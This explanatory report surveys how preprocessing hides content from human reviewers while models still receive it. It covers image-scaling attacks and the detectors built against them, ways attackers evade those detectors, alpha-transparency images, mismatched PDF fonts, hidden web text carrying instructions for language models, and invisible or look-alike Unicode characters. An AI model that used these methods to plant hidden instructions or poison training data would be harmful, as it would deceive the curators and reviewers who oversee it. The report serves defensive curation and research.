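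Quiring and colleagues suspect that a programming error affected part of the evaluation in *Decamouflage*. The paper reported that the average squared difference between two pictures was excellent for detecting attacks and that the peak signal-to-noise ratio was poor. But the ratio is calculated directly from that difference, so both should separate altered pictures from clean ones equally well. The 2023 study didn't test the three-way vote.

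### Looking for peaks in the right places

Counting bright spots can also mislead because ordinary pictures can have several. Quiring and colleagues show a photograph of a car's radiator grille whose regular bars produce bright spots in the spectrum. They therefore look for spots only where an image-scaling attack would put them.

A scaling algorithm samples the picture at regular intervals, so the pixels an attacker has to change form a regular grid. Suppose a picture is 896 pixels wide and the software shrinks it to 224. The scaling ratio is 4, so the changes repeat every four pixels, or 224 times across the picture. They produce a peak at a frequency of 224 cycles per picture width, and another at twice that frequency. In general, along each axis:

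peak frequency = k × side length after downscaling

Here k is a whole number no greater than half the scaling ratio. The formula doesn't depend on what the attacker hid in the picture or where.

The team built two detectors on this idea. The peak-spectrum test measures how strong the spectrum is around the expected positions and ranks the result against the rest of the spectrum. The peak-distance test finds the strongest peak around each expected position and measures its distance from that position. A short average distance suggests an attack.

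Both tests require the size of the shrunken picture. The developer of a model knows this size, but someone checking a public collection would have to try every likely one. Each check can produce false positives, so checking five sizes at a false-positive rate of 1% each could flag up to 5% of clean pictures.

### Comparing a picture with a cleaned copy

The other approach, which Quiring and colleagues call spatial analysis, works directly with the pixels. The older tests that shrink and enlarge a picture belong to this group because they make the hidden content easier to see. The team added tests that remove it instead.

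These tests apply the selective median or random filter to repair the pixels that the scaling algorithm will use, then compare the repaired picture with the original. An ordinary picture changes little, but an altered one changes a lot because it loses its hidden content.

A small trigger barely affects a comparison of two whole pictures, so the team also designed tests that compare them patch by patch. The patch-clean test shrinks the original and the repaired picture and checks whether any patch differs between them much more than average. A targeted version works at full size and examines only the pixels that the scaling algorithm uses.

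### How much the detectors caught

The 2023 study compared 19 detection methods on ImageNet photographs, covering seven vulnerable combinations of library and algorithm. For each combination, the team had 585 successfully altered pictures and 585 clean ones. It used half of each group to set thresholds for a target false-positive rate of 1% and the other half for testing.

The table shows the average accuracy of the most informative methods. In the middle column, the hidden picture made up only 30% of a blend with the original.

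| Method | Whole picture replaced | Faint blend | Small black square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak distance | 100% | 99.7% | 81.0% |
| Peak spectrum | 99.9% | 99.7% | 89.8% |
| Comparison with median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 93.5% | 50.2% |
| Histogram test from 2019 | 98.9% | 92.5% | 50.4% |
| Targeted patch-clean | 96.5% | 60% or less | 76.4% |
| Patch-clean | 50.0% | 60% or less | 75.7% |

Accuracy isn't the share of attacks caught. Half of the test pictures were clean, so a detector that never raised an alarm would still score 50%. The relationship is:

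accuracy = (share of altered pictures caught + share of clean pictures passed) ÷ 2

In the small-square test, the peak-spectrum test passed 98.9% of clean pictures and had an accuracy of 89.8%, so it caught about 81% of the altered ones. The paper says that spatial analysis can detect "at least three out of four attacks" of this kind, but an accuracy of 76.4% means that it caught only about 54%.

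The peak-spectrum test's accuracy also depended on the trigger's appearance. It was 93.0% for a slightly larger black circle but only 78.8% for a rainbow-colored square, whose mixed colors produced weaker peaks. The lower figure is equivalent to catching about 59% of the rainbow squares. The test didn't require knowing the trigger in advance, since thresholds set with one trigger worked just as well for the others.

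The best detection method depends partly on the scaling algorithm. Bicubic scaling uses more pixels than nearest-neighbor scaling, so an attacker has to alter more of them. This strengthens the peaks that the peak-spectrum test relies on but leaves more pixels for the targeted patch-clean test to repair. With TensorFlow's algorithms, the peak-spectrum test improved from 84.8% under nearest-neighbor scaling to 93.5% under bicubic, while the patch-clean test fell from 86.2% to 62.0%.

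### When the attacker knows the detector

Frequency analysis did best in the ordinary tests, but the ranking of detection methods reverses when the attacker adapts to the detector. Quiring and colleagues found that an attacker who knew about frequency analysis could hide or disguise the peaks it relies on.

The scores for these attacks suggest that the test set had about two altered pictures for every clean one, so a detector that missed every attack would score about 33%. Both frequency tests fell to about 33% on the small square. The backdoor still worked about as well as before, or slightly better.

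The attacker had to give up more to evade detection when hiding a complete picture. The accuracy of the peak-distance test fell to 62% while 99% of the hidden pictures still had the intended effect. Lowering the accuracy of the peak-spectrum test to a similar level left the attack with a success rate of 84%. The full-size pictures also lost brightness and contrast in both cases.

An attacker may not need a special method to evade detection. Saving the altered pictures as JPEG files reduced the peak-spectrum test's accuracy on small squares from 87% to 71% at the strongest compression tested.

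The case for spatial analysis relies more on argument than on new attacks. Enlarging a picture uses each pixel several times, so whatever appears in the shrunken copy also appears in the enlarged one. The team checked that the common libraries work this way. Comparing the versions pixel by pixel also takes into account where the pixels are, which the histogram test ignores. The tests that use a cleaned copy rely on the median and random filters, which had already withstood attempts to hide a complete picture from them.

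This reasoning doesn't apply to small triggers, which spatial analysis can detect only by dividing the image into patches. The team acknowledges that an attacker might spread a trigger over several patches but didn't test this. The study therefore doesn't show that any detector reliably catches small triggers when the attacker knows how the detector works.

Quiring and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, so that an attacker has to defeat both. This also changes the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. For the small black square, without an adaptive attacker, the results were:

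| Combination | Altered pictures caught | Clean pictures flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best frequency test and best spatial test, either one enough | 86.0% | 2.0% |
| Four best tests, majority vote | 72.7% | 0.0% |
| Four best tests, any one enough | 87.1% | 4.9% |

### A billion pictures

False-positive rates that look small in a laboratory become a serious problem in a large dataset. Suppose a curator checks one billion pictures, 1,000 of which hide a small trigger, with a detector that has a false-positive rate of 1%. The detector flags about ten million clean pictures. If it also catches 81% of the altered ones, only 810 of the flagged pictures, or about one in 12,000, contain a trigger.

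One person would need about 350 eight-hour days to look at each flagged picture for one second. At ten seconds each, which is still quick for comparing a full-size picture with its shrunken copy, the job would take about 14 years of full-time work.

Reviewers would also miss some attacks. Kelly (2024) notes in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation* that earlier studies found scaling attacks hard to detect by eye. Professional reviewers would probably do better than most people, especially if they could see the shrunken copies, but they would have just as much work to do.

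A curator could skip the review and delete everything the detector flags. Losing 1% of the pictures is a modest loss for a web dataset, since the LAION-5B team's caption filter removed about 90%. But the curator still wouldn't know whether anyone had attacked the dataset, which was the reason for using a detector. Deletion may also remove a larger share of some kinds of pictures, such as photographs of grilles, fences or woven cloth, if their regular patterns resemble an attack.

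A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks. Reducing the ten million false alarms to 10,000 would require a false-positive rate of 0.001%. The majority vote had a measured rate of 0.0%, but on only about 290 clean test pictures, which is too few to show that it meets this standard. A detector with a true rate of 1% would have about a one-in-twenty chance of flagging none of them. Good evidence for a rate of 0.001% would require a test on about 300,000 clean pictures with no false alarms.

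Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The individual tests in *Decamouflage* took between 3 and 174 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary desktop computer. Even the slowest would process a billion pictures in about 20 days on 100 such machines.

### Detectors from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly aimed to protect trained models that accept images and text. *DE-FIVE* (Zhong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for images that carry malicious instructions, whether or not the attack depends on scaling. One part of the detector measures how much of an image's energy is in high frequencies and how evenly the energy is spread across the spectrum. It doesn't check for peaks where a scaling attack would produce them.

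The other part covers random areas of the picture and measures how the model's internal representation of it shifts. It compares this shift with the average for a small set of known malicious pictures. This suits a company screening uploads to its own model, but a curator looking for altered training data may have neither a suitable model nor any examples of the attack.

Other researchers compare what a picture shows at different sizes. Zeeshan and Satti call such checks a necessary defense. ScaleGuard, the detector by Zhao and colleagues, rejected 28 of 70 attack pictures in its first test. Comparing sizes can find text hidden in coarse shapes, which frequency analysis would probably miss because the text doesn't depend on a regular grid of altered pixels.

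No published study appears to have run a detector for image-scaling attacks on a web-scale dataset. These detectors' false-positive rate on ordinary web images, which include screenshots, scanned pages and repeatedly compressed files, is therefore unknown.

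## What do compression and file conversion change?

Most photographs on the web are JPEG files, so a picture has usually lost some detail before anyone collects it. A downloading tool may compress it again. Preprocessing software also has to decode the file, handle any transparent areas and rotate the picture upright, and programs differ in how they do this. Most of the documented differences are accidental, but researchers have built an attack that exploits the handling of transparency and doesn't depend on scaling.

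### How JPEG works

JPEG saves space by discarding detail that people hardly notice. An encoder goes through these steps:

1. Color conversion. The encoder replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with one brightness value and two color values. Apart from small rounding errors, this loses nothing.
2. Reduced color resolution. People see fine detail in brightness better than in color, so the encoder usually keeps only one pair of color values for each two-by-two square of pixels. This halves the amount of data and loses information.
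3. Blocks. The encoder divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 values, which loses nothing.
4. Frequency coefficients. A calculation called the discrete cosine transform describes each block as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from a flat one to a fine checkerboard. It produces one number, or coefficient, for the strength of each pattern. This loses almost nothing.
5. Rounding. The encoder divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number. Most of the loss happens here.
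6. Packing. The encoder stores the whole numbers compactly, without further loss.

The rounding step and its reversal look like this:

stored number = round(coefficient ÷ step size)

rebuilt coefficient = stored number × step size

With a step size of 10, a coefficient of 37 becomes 4 in the file and 40 after decoding. A coefficient of 4 becomes 0, and its pattern disappears from the block. The steps are generally larger for fine patterns, so faint one-pixel stripes may turn into plain gray while a gradual change in the color of the sky survives. The quality setting makes all the steps larger or smaller. Parmar and colleagues point out that even the highest setting loses some information, because the encoder still rounds the coefficients and reduces the color resolution.

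A decoder reverses these steps. For the pixel in column m and row n of a block, it calculates:

f(m, n) = Σₖ Σₗ c(k) c(l) F(k, l) cos[(2m + 1)kπ/16] cos[(2n + 1)lπ/16]

Here F(k, l) is the rebuilt coefficient of the pattern with k half-waves across the block and l half-waves down it, where k and l run from 0 to 7. The constant c is √(1/8) for an index of 0 and 1/2 otherwise. Computing all 64 pixels from all 64 coefficients takes 4,096 terms per block, so many decoders use faster methods that give slightly different results.

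A reviewer who opens a JPEG file sees the picture after compression has discarded some detail, so that compression hides nothing from them. The training image differs from the one they saw when software compresses the picture again after the inspection, as img2dataset does by default.

### Invisible changes that a model still learns

Parmar and colleagues measured how much compression changes the features a neural network extracts from a picture. They saved the same 256-by-256-pixel face photographs as lossless PNG files and as JPEG files, then compared the two sets using FID, a score for the difference between image collections that is 0 for identical sets.

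At a quality of 75, Pillow's default, the FID was about 21. The two versions looked the same to a person. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio was at least 39 decibels, which means pixels typically differed by no more than about three brightness levels out of 255. By comparison, StyleGAN2's artificial faces had an FID of about 3 against real photographs.

The effect was stronger for small pictures than for larger ones. FID resizes pictures to 299 pixels before comparing them. Shrinking larger pictures removes some of the traces of compression, but the traces remain when 256-pixel pictures are enlarged.

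Parmar and colleagues also found that a generator partly learns these traces. They trained StyleGAN2 on photographs of churches that the dataset's creators had stored as JPEGs at quality 75. The generated images had an FID of 4.00 when saved losslessly. Compressing them at quality 87 improved the FID to 3.48, even though compression only removed information. This was the best setting, and it was milder than the original 75, which suggests that the generator had already reproduced some but not all of the compression traces.

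The team recommends storing new image datasets as PNG files. This helps people who take their own photographs, but web collections consist largely of files that are already compressed.

### Does compression stop attacks?

Many attacks rely on faint, fine alterations, the kind of detail JPEG discards. Ran and Zhao (2026), in *MissClick*, tested this on two models that locate where to click on a screenshot. With full access to the models, they altered the screenshots slightly and caused a wrong click in about 75% of tasks on one model and 73% on the other. They steered the click to a place they chose 45% and 63% of the time.

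Compressing or blurring the altered screenshots cut the rate of wrong clicks to between 13% and 21%, and the rate of clicks the attacker had chosen to between 2% and 5%. Both methods also lowered the models' accuracy on unaltered screenshots, by up to five percentage points. But the attack wasn't designed to withstand compression or blurring, so these results apply only to an attacker who doesn't expect such processing.

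An attacker who expects compression can use it. In the attack by Zou and colleagues, JPEG compression or downscaling removes the fine detail that had masked a coarser alteration, which then causes the wrong answer.

The two studies tested attacks on different kinds of models, so comparing them doesn't show how much planning for compression would have helped Ran and Zhao. Both also targeted finished models. For training data, compression has a further drawback. In their study of detectors, Quiring and colleagues found that strong JPEG compression made small hidden triggers harder to find. A curator who recompresses everything may therefore weaken some attacks but erase the evidence of others.

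### When two decoders disagree

Differences between decoders are accidental and easy to introduce. *Choosing a JPEG Decoder for PyTorch DataLoaders* (2026) compares the speed of 12 JPEG decoders. A team that switches to a faster one may change the pixels its model receives.

*SysNoise* measured how much such a switch reduces accuracy. The researchers trained image classifiers on pictures prepared with DALI, a library from NVIDIA, and then tested them with other decoders. In a separate test, they converted the pictures to the brightness-and-color format that some hardware uses and back. The table shows the losses in percentage points.

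| Classifier | Original accuracy | Loss with other decoders (average) | Loss after color conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2-0.5 | 64.94% | 1.98 | 0.18 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.39% | 0.98 | 0.09 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 83.43% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 84.63% | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Swin-Base | 83.54% | 0.11 | 0.97 |

Larger models within a family generally lost fewer points. ViT and Swin, which use the transformer design common in newer models, were more sensitive to color conversion than the others. Models that locate objects lost at most 0.04 points when the decoder changed. Changing the resizing method usually caused larger losses. The tiny classifier lost 9.97 points from all the mismatches combined, the most of any classifier in the study. It lost up to 9.31 points from a change of resizing method alone, and only about 0.4 from a change of decoder.

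It isn't clear which decoders are safe to swap. In *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021), a forerunner of *SysNoise*, Wang, Li and colleagues found that ResNet-50's accuracy varied by less than 0.03 points between OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg, and only DALI gave a noticeably different result. But in a later *SysNoise* experiment, a ResNet-50 trained with Pillow lost 1.1 points when FFmpeg decoded the test pictures. Different versions or settings may explain the disagreement, so a team that plans to change decoders would do better to measure the effect on its own model.

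Choosing a decoder at random for each step of training nearly removed the problem. The resulting model scored between 76.4% and 76.5% with all three decoders. Random selection makes a model more reliable, but an auditor who wants to reproduce its exact input must know which decoder handled each picture.

These differences give an attacker no obvious place to hide a picture. Wang and colleagues describe them as no more than one brightness level, which can change a classifier's answer in borderline cases but is far too little to make a picture of a cat look like a dog.

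### Transparent pictures

PNG, WebP and several other formats can store a fourth value for each pixel beside red, green and blue. This alpha value runs from 0 for fully transparent to 1 for fully opaque. A viewer uses it to blend the pixel with the background behind the picture:

displayed value = alpha × stored value + (1 − alpha) × background value

Suppose a pixel has a stored brightness of 40 and an alpha of 0.2. A viewer with a white background displays it as light gray, with a brightness of 0.2 × 40 + 0.8 × 255 = 212, while a viewer with a black background displays it as almost black, with a brightness of 8. Many image models accept only three color values per pixel, so the software that prepares their input often drops the alpha value. The model then receives 40, a dark gray that neither viewer displays.

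Dropping an image's alpha values can ruin it by accident. If a black logo has a transparent background whose pixels are stored as black, the result is a solid black rectangle.

*AlphaDog* (Xia and Chen, 2025) uses the mismatch as an attack. In its images, the stored colors show the picture meant for the model, and the alpha values make an ordinary viewer display a different one. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model or its input size. The attack works if the software drops the alpha values and people view the file on the expected background.

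The formula also limits the attack. Blending with white can only make a pixel lighter, so the picture people see must be at least as light as the hidden one at every point. To pair two arbitrary pictures, an attacker has to lighten the visible one and darken the hidden one. Each pixel also has a single alpha value for all three colors, so the attack works only on grayscale pictures and the gray parts of color pictures. That still includes X-rays and many other medical images.

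Xia and Chen made 6,500 attack images and tested them on 100 image-recognition systems, 80 open-source and 20 commercial. They report a 100% success rate, but the slides for their conference talk list two exceptions. Google's Bard chatbot and its Cloud Vision service added a black or white background instead of dropping the alpha values. The 100% therefore seems to apply only to systems that drop them. Success is almost guaranteed in those systems, since the model correctly recognizes an ordinary picture that people can't see, so the more useful finding is how many systems drop the alpha values.

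*Exposing AI Oversights*, an article from the University of Texas at San Antonio, where Xia and Chen did the research, includes a demonstration in which Bard describes a city skyline as a dog catching a frisbee. This is hard to reconcile with the slides, unless Google changed the software between tests or Bard used a different background from the viewer's screen. According to the article, Xia and Chen were working with Google, Amazon and Microsoft to fix the weakness.

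Twenty people also looked at attack images, and all of them identified the harmless picture, but the group was small and the result depends on the image-viewing software. In *Transparency Attacks*, McKee and Noever (2024) found, with a similar method, that the hidden picture could become visible when the software's background was dark instead of light. They also reported a low success rate unless they adjusted the pairs of pictures by hand.

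### Transparency in training data and video

In a small experiment, McKee and Noever trained the classifier MobileNetV2 on two sets of airplane photographs that people could not tell apart, though one set had a mushroom cloud in its stored colors. The trained model distinguished the sets with 100% accuracy.

The experiment confirms that a model can learn from a picture its trainer never sees. Poisoning requires this, but the experiment doesn't show an attacker changing how a model treats ordinary pictures. Xia and Chen likewise list data poisoning as a possible use of their attack, but their results are for systems that were already trained.

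In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Yi, Zhou and colleagues (2025) extended the attack to video. They combined pairs of driving videos, hiding one in the other, and ran five object detectors on the results. For every combined video, the detected objects matched the hidden video better than the visible one.

They also tested 6,660 combined videos on Open-VCLIP, a model that matches videos with descriptions. It ranked the hidden video's label first in 71.56% of cases and the visible video's label first in 0.06%. The hidden label was in the top five in 90.68% of cases. The paper's text gives 90.68% as the rate for first place, and its abstract puts the success rate at 100% across all tests, but the paper's table supports neither statement.

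File formats make the video attack less practical on the open web. According to the team's comparison, MP4, one of the most common formats, doesn't store alpha values, so converting a video to MP4 discards them. The background color also varies between video players, with most that the team checked using black but YouTube's using gray.

### Flattening pictures consistently

The remedy is to flatten each picture by blending it with a fixed background and then discarding the alpha values. Only one set of colors remains, so people and models that use the flattened copy receive the same picture. Yi and colleagues suggest a black background for video, to match what most players display.

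Flattening works only if the reviewer looks at the flattened copy. If the software flattens a picture onto a black background but the reviewer opens the original on a white one, the reviewer still sees a different image from the one the software uses. This might be what happened with Bard.

Noever and McKee (2025), in *Exploiting Alpha Transparency in Images to Manipulate AI Recommender Systems*, warn that flattening an image removes legitimate transparency. This matters little for a model that accepts only three color values per pixel, though a white logo flattened onto a white background will disappear. They also suggest displaying an image on several backgrounds in turn, which would reveal hidden content to a reviewer.

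Neither team tested these remedies, but the case for flattening follows from the formula, and flattening doesn't require recognizing an attack. Xia and Chen also propose a detector that looks for the gap between the pale and dark brightness ranges, and they report that it caught all of their attack images. Flattening is safer for a training pipeline because it also fixes the accidental cases.

### Photographs that arrive sideways

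Cameras often store a portrait photograph on its side and add an orientation tag to the file. A photo viewer uses the tag to display the picture upright, but a program that reads only the pixels loads it sideways.

*Which Way Is Up?* (2026) examined five models that reconstruct three-dimensional scenes from photographs. In October 2026, the official software for four of them ignored the tag that records how a photograph should be rotated for display. In one part of a public photo collection, 40 of the 155 pictures that display as portraits depend on this tag to rotate them.

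On 30 test scenes, turning the sideways photographs upright raised one model's score for estimating camera positions from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect, but lowered another's from 0.80 to 0.66. Tags can also be wrong, as in a second collection where the original files of all 34 sideways photographs were tagged as upright.

Researchers can make this mistake in their own experiments. *Vision-Encoder Behavioral Fingerprints of Image-to-Image Generative Models* (2026) reports that ignored orientation tags affected between 7% and 28% of the images in its pilot studies. The researchers had to fix 13 places in their code that loaded images, replacing them with a shared loader that applies the tag. These were all accidents, and neither paper describes an attack that uses orientation tags.

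### Resampling sound

Aliasing can also occur in sound recordings, along one dimension instead of two. Suppose a program converts a recording from 48,000 samples a second to 16,000, a common rate for speech models, by keeping every third sample. The new recording can represent frequencies only up to 8,000 cycles a second. A tone at 15,000, which many older people can't hear, becomes a clearly audible tone at 1,000. Proper resampling software prevents this by filtering out frequencies above 8,000 before it discards samples.

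At the Black Hat Europe 2025 security conference, Trail of Bits named audio transformations as another preprocessing step that could carry hidden instructions to a model. The talk's published summary lists successful attacks only for images, so audio attacks remain a plausible extension of the same principle.

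## What can text extraction and tokenization hide from a reader?

A transparent image can show people one picture and a model another because the file holds both. The text a language model receives from a document can also differ from what a reader sees. The difference can arise when a program extracts the text, when it handles unusual characters, or when the tokenizer splits the text.

### What a PDF displays and what it stores

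A PDF file stores each letter as a code. The code is linked to a drawing that appears on the page, and a separate table can determine which letter a program outputs when someone searches or copies the text. Liu and Ming explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (2026) that this separation helps search and accessibility tools handle unusual fonts. The PDF standard doesn't require the drawing and the table to agree, so a page can show an R where a text extractor outputs an A.

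In *PDF Mirage*, Markwood, Shen and colleagues (2017) used custom fonts to exploit the gap between the text a PDF displays and the text software extracts from it. They attacked three kinds of service, including software that assigns conference papers to reviewers by comparing the words in each submission with those in the reviewers' own papers. The team rebuilt such a system with 114 reviewers and 2,094 of their papers. To steer 100 test papers toward chosen reviewers, they changed the stored keywords but kept the displayed words the same.

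The team also scrambled part of the stored text in ten published papers, aiming for a score of 5% to 15% on the plagiarism checker Turnitin. A score of zero would have looked suspicious because ordinary papers share common phrases. The team then submitted five well-known papers, masked with gibberish, to four search engines. The attack worked on Bing, Yahoo and DuckDuckGo but failed on Google, which indexed the papers and later removed them.

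Nobody trained a language model in these experiments, but anyone who builds a text dataset from PDFs must also choose between the stored text and the visible page.

Liu and Ming tested 25 mismatches of this general kind on 16 PDF tools and seven commercial AI services. Every mismatch affected at least one tool, and 12 to 21 of them worked on each service.

Some mismatches come from the order in which visible text is extracted. Suppose a page shows A and B on the first line, C and D on the second, and E and F on the third. A person reads A, B, C, D, E, F. If the file stores the left column first, some extractors output A, C, E, B, D, F. A filter that looks for hidden text finds nothing wrong, because every letter is visible.

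The software around the model mattered more than the model itself. One web service seemed to resist the attacks when the PDFs were short, but the stored text reached the model when they were longer. Liu and Ming suggest that the service may switch from page images to text extraction for longer documents.

Their study covers documents that users upload, so it applies to training data only by analogy, though a fairly close one, because some of the same tools also prepare text in bulk. *AdaParse* (2025), which describes a system for converting PDFs on a large scale, notes that these tools output all the embedded text and that some authors scramble this text on purpose to obstruct extraction. A dataset can therefore contain nonsense from a page that reads normally.

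### Reading the page instead

Optical character recognition (OCR) identifies letters from an image of the page the reader sees. This removes most differences between the extracted text and the visible text, but it takes longer and introduces errors.

Markwood and colleagues proposed checking the fonts instead. A typical paper in their comparison had 50,000 to 75,000 characters, but its fonts contained only 100 to 2,000 that needed checking. Their program draws each of these once, recognizes its shape, and compares the result with the letter recorded for it in the file. A list of known look-alikes prevents false alarms over pairs such as p and þ. This method can detect a font that displays the wrong letters, but not white text in an ordinary font.

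*Found but Not Read* (2026) measured how much OCR loses when models answer questions about documents. Adding OCR text to the page images improved the answers, but adding the PDF's own stored text improved them about twice as much. On average, the best single passage of OCR text contained 76% of the tokens in the excerpt that held the answer. Better OCR would presumably lose less, but for now a curator who uses it to guard against a few deceptive files may have to accept less accurate copies of all the others.

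### What web extractors keep

Web pages can also contain text that readers don't see. *PhantomLint* (2025) lists several ways to hide it, including letters in the background color, tiny letters and text placed outside the visible page. Many academic papers have turned out to contain white text with instructions for language models.

Hidden text is common even where nobody intends an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub and found hidden text in 3.4% of them. Nearly all of it was in HTML comments, which are notes in a page's source that browsers don't display. A dataset built from the source would include these notes unless a later step removed them.

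Whether hidden text reaches a model depends partly on the extractor. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Extractor*, compared three that developers of large public datasets have used:

- jusText divides a page into blocks and judges each by features such as its length and its share of links and common words.
- Trafilatura also tries to keep lists, tables and comments.
- Resiliparse uses simpler rules and is built for speed.

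The team ran all three extractors on the same pages, then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters, 61% passed with only one extractor. Combining the passing pages from all three increased the amount of text by up to 71%.

The differences were especially large for tables. jusText generally deleted them, while Resiliparse and Trafilatura formatted them differently and sometimes damaged them. The team trained seven-billion-parameter models on data of which 20% came from pages with tables. On questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, compared with 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText.

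General benchmarks hardly show these losses. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) reports average scores of 44.0% for Resiliparse, 44.7% for jusText and 44.3% for Trafilatura, compared with 40.6% for Common Crawl's ready-made text. A team choosing among the three extractors by benchmark score would have little reason to notice that one of them had deleted the tables.

These comparisons measured which pages were kept and how well models performed, not how much hidden text each extractor kept. An extractor that works from tags and text patterns doesn't render the page, so it may be unable to detect white text on a white background.

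Hidden text that survives extraction can affect training. *ExpShield* (2024) describes how website owners can add invisible text so that models memorize less of the visible text. It reports that its measure of memorization fell close to zero for almost all the texts tested. An extractor that removes the hidden text would also remove this protection.

The order of extraction and filtering also matters. Some website owners set traps that feed endless machine-generated pages to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested pages from such traps against a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. HTML tags are very predictable, so a page of nonsense looks more like ordinary writing to the filter if the tags haven't been removed first.

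A trap called Nepenthes produced pages of nonsense based on books. With the tags left in, 68.1% of these pages passed the filter, compared with only 1.2% after text extraction. Both tests used the same filter, but the first applied it to a version of the pages that no model would train on.

Pages from another trap, Iocaine, consist mostly of links. Trafilatura found no main text in 1,999 of 2,000 pages, so those pages disappeared at extraction. The other two extractors kept the link text, and a later filter removed it. A curator can't tell from the final dataset alone which step removed the pages.

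### Characters that readers can't see or tell apart

Even correctly extracted text can mislead a reader. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to each character, covers well over 100,000 characters from many writing systems. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, studied four ways in which stored text can differ from its appearance:

- Invisible characters take up no space on the screen. Some have legitimate uses, such as controlling whether neighboring letters join.
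- Look-alike letters have different numbers but the same or nearly the same shape. The Latin a and the Cyrillic а are an example.
- Direction controls help programs display Arabic or Hebrew alongside English. They can also make the order on the screen differ from the order in the file.
- Deletion controls, such as the backspace character, can make a program hide neighboring text that is still in the file.

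In one of the team's examples, a reader sees an instruction to send money to account 1234, but the file stores the digits in reverse. A translation program works from the stored order, so the account number in its French version is 4321.

The team tested eight models, five public and three commercial, on five language tasks. It allowed up to five changes per text and searched for the most damaging ones by querying the model repeatedly. A single change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them.

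In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the attacker could get a chosen answer up to 80.0% of the time, compared with about 33% without changes. In a name-recognition test, the rate reached 90.2%, though the team counted an attack as successful if even one word got the chosen label. Invisible characters had no effect on the name-recognition model or on one that classified emotions. The team suspected that the tokenizers ignored these characters or that the models' training data had included them.

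These experiments all relied on querying finished models, which a poisoner usually can't do. In the translation test, finding the changes took an average of 432 seconds per sentence. The results show how badly models of that period handled unusual characters, but not whether an attacker could use such characters to plant chosen behavior during training.

A more recent study, *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (Li, Eichler and colleagues, 2025), tested what models learn from invisible characters. Its method lets authors check whether someone has fine-tuned a model on their work, meaning trained an existing model further on it. Each author adds a sequence of invisible characters to the documents before publishing them. Later, the author gives the model the first half of the sequence and checks whether it produces the second half.

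To rule out coincidence, the author picks the sequence at random from a set of K candidates and keeps the others unused. The test then ranks the used sequence against the unused ones:

false-positive rate ≤ k ÷ K

Here k is the lowest rank that counts as a match. If there are 100 candidates and only first place counts, a model that never trained on the documents has at most a 1% chance of a match.

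With 40 marked documents, 4% of the total, the test detected 96.7% of the cases in which a model had trained on the marked texts, with no false positives. The models, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, are old and small by current standards. But the marks survived six standard cleaning pipelines, including those for FineWeb and Dolma, and ten tokenizers, including GPT-4o's, recognized them. This is good evidence that invisible characters can pass through ordinary preprocessing and that a model can learn from them. The marks were harmless, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could plant a backdoor the same way.

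### What Unicode normalization repairs

Unicode normalization is only a partial remedy for lookalike text because it wasn't designed to detect deception. The mildest form makes the two encodings of é identical. A stronger form, called compatibility normalization, also converts stylistic variants, such as extra-wide letters, to their ordinary versions. Neither form changes a Cyrillic а to a Latin a, because they are different letters that look the same.

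| Difference in the stored text | Does normalization remove it? | What else can help |
|---|---|---|
| é as one character or two | Yes | Nothing needed |
| Extra-wide or mathematical letters | Only the compatibility form | Nothing further needed |
| Cyrillic а in a Latin word | No | A table that maps look-alikes to common letters |
| Zero-width characters | No | Deleting them |
| Direction controls | No | Deleting them or storing the text in display order |

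The extra steps can damage legitimate text. Some languages need invisible characters to display words correctly, and a table that turns Cyrillic letters into Latin ones would ruin a Russian sentence. A program might convert look-alikes only in words that mix alphabets, but it would still miss a word written entirely in look-alikes.

*DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how normalization affects a detector of AI-written English. The normalization includes using a table to replace look-alike letters and deleting invisible formatting characters. The team trained the detector on normalized text, then tested it on altered AI-written texts that had not been normalized. With its threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate, the detector recognized 11.05% of the texts with look-alike letters and 1.12% of those with zero-width spaces. When the team normalized the test texts too,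 both figures rose to 96.98%, the same as for unaltered texts.

Normalizing the training data reduced 1,892 sample texts to 1,223 distinct ones, because many altered copies became identical to their originals. This helps a curator remove duplicates, but a model trained on the normalized data gets no examples of altered text, and it did badly on later inputs that had not been normalized. A detector trained on the raw text did much better on altered inputs. Even without normalization, it recognized 85.78% of the texts with look-alike characters and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces.

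### How one letter changes the tokens

Most language models use a tokenizer based on byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a sample of text, and adds the joined pair to its vocabulary. It repeats this until the vocabulary is large enough.

Suppose the sample contains "hat" six times, "that" four times and "than" three times. The pair h and a occurs 13 times, more than any other, so the program first creates "ha". The most common pair is now "ha" and t, with ten occurrences, which gives "hat". Next comes t and "hat", with four, which gives "that". If the process stops there, the finished tokenizer splits words like this:

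| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| that | that |
| than | t, ha, n |
| thаt, with a Cyrillic а | t, h, а, t |

The two versions of "that" look the same, but the one with a Cyrillic а is four tokens instead of one. None of the tokenizer's joined pairs contains this letter, so the tokenizer can't combine the letters around it. Mady and colleagues found that the tokenizers of all three models they compared split words with look-alike letters in this way.

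Looking at the model input helps less here than with images, because a reviewer who converts the four tokens back into text sees "that" again. Reviewers need a display that shows token boundaries or names unusual characters.

### Tokens that the model hardly ever saw

Mismatches can also arise by accident, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. A string common in the tokenizer's sample gets its own token but may be almost absent from the training data. The model then learns little about the token and may produce nonsense when it appears.

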